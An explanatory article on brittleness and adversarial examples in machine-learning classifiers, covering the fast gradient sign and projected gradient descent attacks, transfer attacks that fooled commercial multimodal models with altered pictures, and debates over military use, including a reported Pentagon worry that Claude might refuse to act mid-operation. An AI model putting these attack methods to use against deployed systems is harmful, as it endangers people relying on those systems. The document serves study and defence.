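# Brittleness and adversarial fooling of machine-learning systems in military and civilian use

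## What it means to fool a learned system

Machine learning means building a program from examples instead of writing out its rules. To make software that distinguishes tanks from trucks, a programmer collects thousands of pictures, labels each one "tank" or "truck", and runs a procedure that adjusts the software until its answers match the labels. Programs built this way now analyze medical scans, find pedestrians in front of cars, compare faces with police photographs and pick out military objects in drone video.

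Such a program may do very well in tests and then fail abruptly when its input changes in a way that a person would find unimportant. Engineers call this brittleness. The failure is often unintended, as when the light is unusual or a hospital has bought a new scanner. But someone can also cause it deliberately, by altering an input so that the program gets it wrong though a person would not. The altered input is called an adversarial example. People who study these systems disagree about how far either kind of failure should count against using them on roads, in hospitals or in weapons.

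### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a learned program that assigns an input to one of several categories. A detector finds the objects in an image and gives the location and category of each. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, gives a simplified example in which an image has only four numbers (56, 231, 24 and 2) and the categories are cat, dog and ship. The classifier has four weights and a constant for each category. To score a category, it multiplies each number in the image by the matching weight, adds up the results and adds the constant. Cat scores −96.8, dog 437.9 and ship about 61, so the classifier chooses "dog", the category with the highest score.

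If the picture shows a cat, those weights are bad, and training is the search for better ones. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs. A typical network of that time had hundreds of millions of them and learned from hundreds of millions of labelled examples. The network produces scores for each example in a small batch, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between those scores and the correct label into a single number, which is large when the answer is badly wrong and close to zero when it is right. The training procedure then computes the gradient, which gives how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches until the average loss stops falling.

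Most classifiers also convert their scores into percentages. They usually do this by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the share given to the correct category, which is 0.41 if the first category was correct and 2.41 if the third was. People usually read the top percentage as the classifier's confidence. This can mislead them, because the percentage is a rescaled score that the calculation doesn't check against how often the classifier is right. The percentages also add up to 100 even when the picture shows none of the available categories.

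The decision boundary between "cat" and "dog" is the set of inputs for which the two scores tie. If a classifier only adds up weighted numbers, the boundary is flat, which is too crude for photographs. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixel values, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may be nearly identical. Deep networks stack many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them, which lets the boundary bend. The boundary lies in a space with one dimension for each pixel value in the image. Even the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard practice dataset, have 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so nobody can inspect the boundary by looking at it. Fooling a classifier means pushing an input across the boundary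 without changing its true category.

### What a test score measures

After training, developers try the classifier on a test set of examples they kept back. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. A high test score shows that the classifier has done more than memorise the training pictures. But the test pictures come from the same collection, so the score estimates performance only on pictures of that kind. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, treat this as a limitation of the whole framework, because developers measure performance as the share of mistakes in testing and then use the system on data that differ from the training data.

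That difference is called distribution shift. For example, a phone app trained to name birds from sharp daylight photographs might be given a blurred one taken at dusk from directly below. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that handle images and text together, says that models with strong scores on familiar tests may degrade sharply on inputs such as charts, screenshots, medical images, and images with odd lighting or viewpoints. The shift can also be too slight for anyone to identify. Recht and colleagues built a second test set for ImageNet, the most influential photograph collection in the field, and followed the original method closely. In theory the two sets should not have differed, yet models trained on ImageNet did worse on the new one, as *LAION-C* (2025), a later benchmark of shifted images, recounts. *LAION-C* concludes that a model's results on familiar data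 only partly predict its results on shifted data, and that the only reliable way to measure the latter is to test on shifted data.

The confidence figure is not a dependable warning either. *OODBench* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, reports that every model scored significantly lower on its hard shifted images than on ordinary ones, and that deep-learning models often give false answers to such data with high confidence. An operator who plans to step in whenever confidence drops may therefore get no signal when the model is wrong.

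### The formal definition

Distribution shift alters a whole stream of inputs. An adversarial example is a single input that someone has altered by design. Write x for the original input, y for its true label, x′ for the altered input and f for the classifier, so that f(x) is the answer it gives. Suppose it gets the original right, so f(x) = y. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, while the true label of x′ is still y.

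The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, the bars stand for its size, and ε (epsilon) is a small limit that the researcher fixes in advance. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack untargeted if any wrong answer satisfies the attacker and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) gives the two usual measures of a perturbation's size. One is the largest single change, so that a limit of ε means no number in the image may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once. The other is overall length, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. In a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values run from 0 to 1, shifting every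 value by 8/255 gives a largest single change of 0.03 and an overall length of 1.74. Switching just one value from 0 to 1 gives exactly 1 on both measures. The single switch is therefore about thirty times larger than the faint shift by the first measure, but smaller by the second. A claim that a system resists "small" perturbations is hard to interpret without the measure and the limit.

The condition that the true label stays the same is hard to check because no formula computes a true label. Researchers therefore pick an ε at which they trust that a person's answer would not change. The resulting perturbation is sometimes invisible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an ordinary image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to them. In their tests on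 handwritten digits, however, they let every value change by a quarter of the range. The changes are visible, but people still read the digits easily. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The definition also leaves out many changes that can fool a system. Turning a photograph by a few degrees hardly matters to a person but can change many of its pixel values by a lot, and Mądry and colleagues list small rotations among the natural changes that the usual measures fail to capture. A printed pattern stuck to an object can also change the pixel values by far more than any small ε allows. Mathematicians need a small ε to prove things, but the definition's other condition, that a person looking at the same scene would still get it right, is the one that matters to a driver or a soldier.

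### From spam filters to image networks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on adversarial examples to 2004, although many papers date their discovery to 2014. The early work dealt with junk email. A typical filter of the time gave each word a weight based on how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocked a message when the sum of the weights passed a threshold. Spammers learned to misspell words typical of spam and to add words typical of legitimate mail.

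In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured the effect of the padding on a filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Without padding, the filter missed 94 spam messages (false negatives) and blocked two legitimate ones (false positives). The researchers then let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message, starting with those that counted most strongly as signs of legitimate mail. The filter missed all 481, and the messages still worked as advertisements because the spammer had removed nothing.

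The same team ran a side experiment that separates this from distribution shift. They trained a filter on the linguistics list and tested it on a quite different body of email, with no spammer reacting to it. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on the second body of email. This one mild shift is little evidence about shifts in general, and others do far more damage. But unlike ordinary drift, a spammer's changes depend on how the filter works, so each repair also changes the next attack. Biggio and Roli report that spammers began putting their text inside pictures in 2005, and once filters could read that text, the spammers covered the pictures with noise.

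Research has also split between malicious changes and natural shift. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of attacks and defences, defines robustness as correct output under malicious changes and puts natural shift out of scope. A product can therefore come with thorough evidence about how it handles attacks but none about how it handles natural shift, or the reverse.

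The subject became famous when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the common assumption that a good network would give stable answers for pictures very similar to one it had classified correctly. They used several networks, including AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the day. For each picture they searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and in every case they found one that was hard to see. In one randomly chosen set, every altered photograph was classified as "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The team called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", which is still the standard term.

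They also used handwritten digits to compare random noise with changes computed to fool a classifier. Under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Running a system on noisy pictures is therefore a poor test of how well it resists attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues likened a classifier with excellent test scores to a "Potemkin village", convincing on inputs that normally occur but a sham on others.

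### What the attacker has to know

An attack of the kind Szegedy and colleagues carried out adjusts the example until the model gives a wrong answer, whereas training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on fixed examples. The attacker needs the weights to do this directly. An attack made with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. The main reason for studying such a strong assumption, according to NIST, is that it shows how a system performs against the worst possible opponent.

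Real opponents usually know less than Dalvi's simulated spammer, who knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that such complete knowledge was unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. An attack made without access to the model's internals is called a black-box attack. In one form, the attacker sends the system many slightly different inputs and uses the answers to find the boundary. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and Roli add that "black box" overstates the attacker's ignorance, because someone who knows that a system recognises animals in photographs also knows that it learned from photographs of animals.

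An enemy's targeting software is unlikely to answer an attacker's queries. The attacker can instead build a stand-in model, compute a white-box attack on it, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks can transfer even between networks trained on different pictures, but success rates varied widely. With two small digit classifiers of different widths, examples that fooled the narrower one every time caused errors in the wider one 6.6% of the time, and in the other direction the figure was 20.3%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either. Examples built on a third, much simpler classifier fooled both networks nearly half the time, but those perturbations were also more than twice as large.

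Transfer is even harder against commercial systems whose makers keep the internals secret. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this to the wider gap between such a system and any stand-in, and reports better results from computing the perturbation against several stand-ins at once and varying the input during the computation. For *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers nevertheless fooled GPT-5-series, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 models by submitting altered pictures through their ordinary browser pages. All three described an altered panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza drew descriptions of elephants in their natural surroundings. These individual examples show that the attack can work on widely used products, but not how often it succeeds.

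## Three views of how serious the problem is

Nearly everyone agrees that people can fool learned systems and that these systems also fail without being attacked, but they disagree about what follows from this. Some hold that the weakness is built into the technology, and that learned systems should therefore not make lethal or other grave decisions where an opponent can influence their inputs. Others reply that deliberate attacks are hard to carry out in the field and no worse than the camouflage and jamming that armies already face. A third group thinks attackers get too much attention, because ordinary errors cause most of the harm.

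### The weakness is built in

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested, Google announced that it would stop supplying AI to the US military's drone programme when its contract ended. That August the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), in which the computer scientist Peter Eckersley addressed the planners who would continue without Google.

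Eckersley points out that someone who puts the right markings on an object can make a classifier mistake a harmless thing for a threat, or a threat for something harmless. This is easiest with access to the network's internals but also works fairly well without it, and no defence then known prevented it altogether. An army can't vet what its enemy puts in front of its cameras, so he tells militaries to avoid any machine learning that is "exposed to input" from their adversaries, including indirect input that they could have foreseen. That rules out target selection, fire control, and most command and intelligence work. He still sees large opportunities in logistics, fault diagnosis and defensive cybersecurity.

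He worries about weapons for two further reasons. Weapons of one type share their software, so a hacker who takes control of one drone may be able to take control of all the others of that type. Financial markets and computer networks can generally recover when automated systems trigger each other, but two armies whose weapons react to each other may end up at war. He gives the same warning about automated responses to incoming aircraft and missiles. He also distrusts having a person approve an algorithm's recommendations, because the algorithm is then shaping the choice.

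Alhajjar (2022) writes in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* that armies can't count on attacks being rare, as one might hope in everyday life, because the other side has "the time, energy, and ability" to prepare them. Commanders also most want to send machines into enemy-held ground, because it is the most dangerous place for soldiers, but the enemy has the most control there over what the machines will see.

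In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) argue that engineers will never remove the weakness completely, because operators may know what a system was supposed to learn but "simply cannot be sure" what it did learn, and an opponent can probe for the difference. Their remedy is milder than Eckersley's. They call for a manual override, continued testing while the system is in use, and response teams like those that deal with computer break-ins. A permanent weakness is evidently not enough to rule a system out unless one also believes that some mistakes are too grave, or happen too fast, for an override to help.

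In their opening story, an enemy tricks the vision system of a US tank brigade into identifying grenade flashes as cannon fire, and the crews kill six people on their own side. The story is based on a real event in which the tanks had no computer vision. People can evidently make this mistake without software, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them to catch it when software makes it.

In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) use adversarial examples to argue for human control over weapons. By 2022 most governments agreed that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but not on what that required. The laws of war oblige soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and a school bus in normal use is protected. A network mistook a slightly altered picture of a school bus for an ostrich, an error no human operator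 would have made. A disastrous attack could therefore be stopped by a person with a real say in the decision, whom they call a "fail-safe".

They also respond to the argument that autonomous weapons may one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers. They answer that even a weapon with a better average could commit disastrous errors in situations its designers had not allowed for, and that a person might avoid those errors. The weapon with the better average is preferable if only the total number of wrongful deaths matters, but it may not be if an army should never make certain mistakes that any child would avoid.

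Attackers can also undermine the fail-safe, even if the machine only advises. To overrule the machine sensibly, an operator must know what it has detected and why it recommends a strike, and an attacker can corrupt that information. Amoroso and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a truck too slightly for people to notice. The classifier still labelled the picture "truck", but the accompanying explanation now pointed only to the cloudy sky in the background.

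Like the International Committee of the Red Cross, they want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. Their treaty would also require the remaining systems to be protected against attack and to keep automatic records showing inspectors that a person had been involved. But they don't object to purely defensive systems that fire only at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which reacts faster than any human. They are more permissive than Eckersley on this point.

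Their evidence shows that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone has used them in war. The altered bus was a digital file. In their example closest to field conditions, researchers used a cheap projector to change the lighting on a stop sign until a system classified it as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an argument over whether AI was reliable enough for weapons reached court. It concerned Claude, a large language model, which is a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text, answers in words and can operate other software. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Claude's maker, Anthropic, in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its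 restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the second restriction on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Like Eckersley, Amodei objects to current systems, but his argument doesn't depend on an enemy, because a model may fail without one. Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and says the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's offer to help make the models more reliable. The next day, Anthropic added in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that using current models this way would endanger both troops and civilians. Neither statement gives an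 error rate or describes a test, so outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement of how unreliable the models are.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied with examples, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, the military has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator may be unable to pick out the target by eye, and Michael thinks an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk, since "it's in space and you're just trying to hit something". In another, a laser shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael said that Anthropic offered an exception for each case he raised, but that he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

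These are good examples, and Amoroso and colleagues would probably accept both because the targets are objects. The examples don't show that Claude could do either job, or that any model can safely tell a fighter from a civilian.

Michael also thought existing safeguards were enough, saying there were already "lots of regulations" on autonomy in remarks carried by Breaking Defense (2026). The main one, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means that someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then choose targets without a person approving each one. In April 2026 there was no publicly known case of the Pentagon using a frontier model inside such a weapon. The Pentagon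 has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore largely about who gets to set the limits. In a meeting with Amodei, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

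The Pentagon's own worry about reliability was that Claude might refuse to act. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael recalled asking himself what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the next fight and left American forces at risk. In a memo of 2 March he wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour in the middle of an operation. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk the next day. Michael's remark about manipulation covers AI models in general, so it applies equally to those of Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Eckersley had said something similar in 2018.

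On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful. It found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September, however, an appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, and thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, so neither ruling settles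 whether Claude could be trusted to choose targets.

### Attacks are hard, and older tricks work as well

The best-known experiments give the attacker powers that a real attacker may lack. Justin Gilmer and four colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, whose earlier work helped found the field, made this criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that research on defences mostly studied abstract games unconnected to any particular security problem. In the usual game, the attacker receives a picture and may change it only by an amount too small to notice.

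Few real attackers have to obey that rule. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can keep trying different ones until the filter makes an ordinary mistake. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to specify who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Their criticism makes invisible perturbations look less important, but it offers little reassurance about security, because the attackers they describe have more freedom than those in the laboratory.

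RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, applied the same criticism to the battlefield. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, concludes that attacks meant to hide objects "pose less risk" to the Pentagon than academic research implies. To change the pixels of an image directly, an enemy would first have to break into the network that carries it, and could then do more destructive things than fool a classifier. The alternative is a physical change, such as a pattern painted on or around a vehicle. But the enemy needs to know a lot about the model to design a good pattern, and can't control the height or angle from which a drone will film.

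Easier methods often achieve the same result. Someone who can feed false signals to a radar can deceive the human analyst as well as the software, so has little reason to use a signal that deceives only the software. The defender can also compare several kinds of sensor, so the enemy must fool them all at once. RAND's experiments with a jeep and with radar images broadly supported this reasoning, but those with voice recordings were less reassuring.

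Zhang and colleagues compare AI's vulnerability to that of radio and radar in the Second World War, when both sides relied on equipment that the enemy could defeat. In July 1943, for instance, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Neither side gave up radar, and in RAND's reading, success depended on how quickly each side noticed that a device no longer worked, withdrew it and issued something better. Zhang and colleagues expect a fix for an AI system to take days or weeks to develop, after which a software update might take only hours. They say that once someone has spotted a specific attack, retraining a model against it is often trivial, so an attacker may be able to use each trick only once.

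The comparison is weakest on how quickly people notice a failure. A radar operator whose screen fills with false echoes knows at once that something is wrong, but a detector that misses a hidden missile launcher just reports an empty field. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the time needed to notice depends partly on luck. Retraining a model against one attack also leaves it open to new ones, as the makers of spam filters found. Fast repairs help a great deal over a long war, but they cannot prevent deaths from the first mistake.

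RAND's study also covers only part of what Eckersley and Amoroso and colleagues fear. It deals with false negatives and leaves out decoys and other attempts to cause false positives, as well as attacks delivered through a network. But false positives, such as a weapon mistaking a harmless vehicle for a threat, are the errors most likely to kill civilians. Even if RAND is right that hiding a tank with a computed pattern is impractical, someone might still be able to make a bus look like a target.

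### Ordinary errors do most of the harm

An attack requires someone with a motive, some knowledge and an opportunity, but a system in daily use constantly encounters bad light and unfamiliar objects, which can also make it fail. Even Eckersley, who puts attackers first, describes "more mundane failure modes". Vision systems can identify only the kinds of thing they were trained on, and they "do not know when they are seeing something strange". He thinks this alone makes them dangerous outside a controlled environment.

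Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has made the fullest case that brittleness is the main problem. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she sorts tasks by their uncertainty. Machines can do well at tasks that require skill, such as keeping a car in its lane, or following rules, such as obeying a speed limit. A driver needs knowledge of the situation when a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, and may need expertise in an emergency. Learned systems get worse as uncertainty grows, because they match patterns from past examples and have no reliable way to reason about cases those examples don't cover.

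Cummings also stresses that models need upkeep, because the world keeps changing after training ends and a model that once worked well can become unreliable even if no one alters it. On weapons, she differs from Amoroso and colleagues. She points out that people also make targeting mistakes, and has argued that the debate should focus less on human control of each attack and more on certification, meaning proof from rigorous testing that a weapon performs well enough.

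Critics of biased recognition systems add that errors affect some groups more than others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Using unaltered photographs, they found that the programs were wrong far more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Good average scores had hidden the problem because the people for whom the programs worked badly made up a small share of the usual test pictures. On this view, the harm comes from the normal use of a system on people its makers did not have in mind.

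RAND's report on attackers includes a failure that no attacker caused. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. Zhang and colleagues use the case to warn that one unusual situation can defeat several sensors at once, and that comparing sensors gives no protection if the software combines their data badly.

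Counting known cases may still make attacks look rarer than they are, because investigators examine fatal crashes but the victim of a well-hidden attack may never learn of it. Civilian experience is also a doubtful guide to war, where, as Alhajjar says, the opponent has every reason to try to fool these systems. In practice, an enemy can also exploit ordinary errors, for example by waiting for fog if a detector fails in it.

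### What divides them

Amodei writes as though better models might become fit for autonomous weapons, and Eckersley opposes using learned systems until someone has "robustly solved" the problem. Waltzman and Szayna expect no complete solution. If they are right, governments cannot simply wait for better models and will have to decide how much risk of deception they can accept.

It also matters whether attacks still work at a distance, in bad weather, from a changing angle and against a model the attacker has never seen. Zhang and colleagues base their case on attacks rarely working under these conditions, at least when they are meant to hide things. If they are also right about false positives, the case for keeping learned systems away from targeting has to rest mainly on the errors that Cummings describes.

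Where the money should go depends partly on which kind of failure does the most damage. A defence against painted patterns won't help a car whose software was never trained on images of a person pushing a bicycle across a road. More varied training images may help there, but they won't stop an enemy from searching for whatever the new model still gets wrong.

Finally, nearly everyone in the dispute relies on something outside the model to catch its mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues rely on the human operator, Cummings on testing, Zhang and colleagues on analysts who notice attacks quickly, and the Pentagon on its directive. If operators approve whatever the screen shows them, or testers never try the conditions that matter, even a rare failure can lead to a strike or an arrest.

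## Why small changes to an input change the answer

Whether better models will be harder to fool depends partly on why adversarial examples exist. Researchers have proposed several causes but haven't agreed on one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, write that the field has struggled "even to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist".

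### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that small changes to an input can change a deep network's answer because the network is too simple, behaving much like a plain weighted sum. Researchers had first suspected that the networks' decision boundaries were too twisted.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes tanks from trucks in pictures with 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results, and a higher total means "tank". An attacker may change each value by up to 0.01, which a person would hardly notice. To turn "tank" into "truck", the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so all 10,000 together lower it by 5.

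Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of it cancels out. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so the score typically moves by only 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05.

If the classifier originally gave "tank" 90%, the odds were 9 to 1. Under the usual conversion of scores into percentages, lowering the score by 5 divides those odds by e⁵, or about 148, so "tank" falls to 6%. The random noise typically changes the original 90% by no more than half a percentage point.

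If a model has n inputs with an average weight of size m, and each input can change by at most ε, the attack moves the score by εmn, while random noise moves it by about εm√n. The attack therefore moves the score about √n times as far as the noise does, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that computed changes did much more damage than far heavier noise.

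Mathematicians call a weighted sum of this kind linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered to fool it, so the weakness doesn't require a deep network. Tekeste and colleagues point out that the spam filters attackers evaded in the mid-2000s were also linear.

Deep networks have non-linear steps between their layers, but the most common kind only replaces negative numbers with zero and passes positive numbers on unchanged. As long as none of these steps switches between the two behaviours, the whole network acts as a single weighted sum. Designers like such steps because they make networks easier to train, but if Goodfellow and colleagues are right, these steps also make networks easier to fool.

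### Two attacks that use the gradient

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but an attacker can calculate something similar. The attacker computes the gradient as in training, but for the pixels instead of the weights, to find how much the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. For tiny changes, the loss behaves like a weighted sum in which these gradients are the weights. The best move is then the same as in the tank example: change every value by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. In symbols,

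x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L(x, y) is the loss on picture x with correct label y, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" turns each positive number into +1 and each negative number into −1. If three pixels have gradients of 0.8, −0.002 and 0.1, the attack changes them by +ε, −ε and +ε. It may seem odd to move the second pixel as far as the first. But the limit applies to each pixel separately, so sparing one pixel doesn't allow the attacker to move another one further.

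Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation per picture. It made a CIFAR-10 network mislabel 87% of the test pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. The success of such a crude method supports the linear account, because a single large step should work poorly if the loss curves sharply along the way. The team also tried a much less linear network, whose score drops quickly as a picture becomes less like a stored template. It got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

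A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard test. It works as follows:

1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
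3. Change every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it began, move it back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer rises or after a fixed number of rounds.

The formula is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the correction in step 4, called a projection. With a limit of 8 brightness steps and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 may go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. It then stays at 108 unless the gradient changes sign. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that label instead. The fast gradient sign method is the special case with one step of size ε.

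Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The team took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better, though they could not prove it.

The same experiments produced evidence against the linear account. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture. On a linear classifier, such a change would have made the correct answer more secure. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account directly by tracing where a network's non-linear steps switch. Ordinary pictures and their attacked versions lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

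This rules out the strict version of the account, in which one weighted sum applies to both pictures. A looser version is still possible, because a line with many slight bends can still climb steadily, and thousands of small contributions can still add up. But that version doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people never notice.

### Patterns that predict but that people do not notice

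*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this sensitivity to how classifiers are trained. Training lowers the loss, and any pattern that helps predict the label lowers it, whether or not a person can see the pattern. Training therefore doesn't favor ears or a tail over a faint regularity in the pixels that predicts "cat" equally well.

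"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any rule that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that the number tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. Suppose cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1, and that pointed ears and a faint pattern in the fur each score +1 in a typical cat picture and −1 in a typical dog picture. Both features are useful, but if an invisible change can move the ear score by only 0.1 and the fur score by 3, only the ears are robustly useful.

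To test whether real classifiers use non-robust features, the team first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then chose a target category for each training picture, used projected gradient descent to alter the picture slightly until the network gave the target as its answer, and labelled the altered picture with that target. In one version, the target was always the next category in the dataset's list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". To a person, every label in this version would look wrong.

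They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. It labelled 43.7% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. If the perturbations were meaningless, the network should have learned to call cats deer. When the team chose the target categories at random, accuracy rose to 63.3%. On ImageNet animal photographs sorted into nine groups, accuracy was 64.4% for the first version and 87.9% for the version with random targets, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

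The pictures labelled "deer" in the new network's training data showed cats, so it can only have learned to recognise real deer from the perturbations. The attack had evidently added something to those pictures that also occurs in real pictures of deer and helps to identify them.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained to resist attacks to rebuild the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features this network relied on. A second network, trained on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way, got 85.4% of normal test pictures right. Under a mild attack it got 48.2% right, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures. Both networks were trained the same way, so at least part of the weakness must come from the data.

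### The replies

The online journal Distill published several responses, some of which repeated or varied the experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of features that people use. He trained a very simple classifier that used only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random target labels, so such traces explain part of that result. With the shifted labels it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result with shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the higher figure with random labels.

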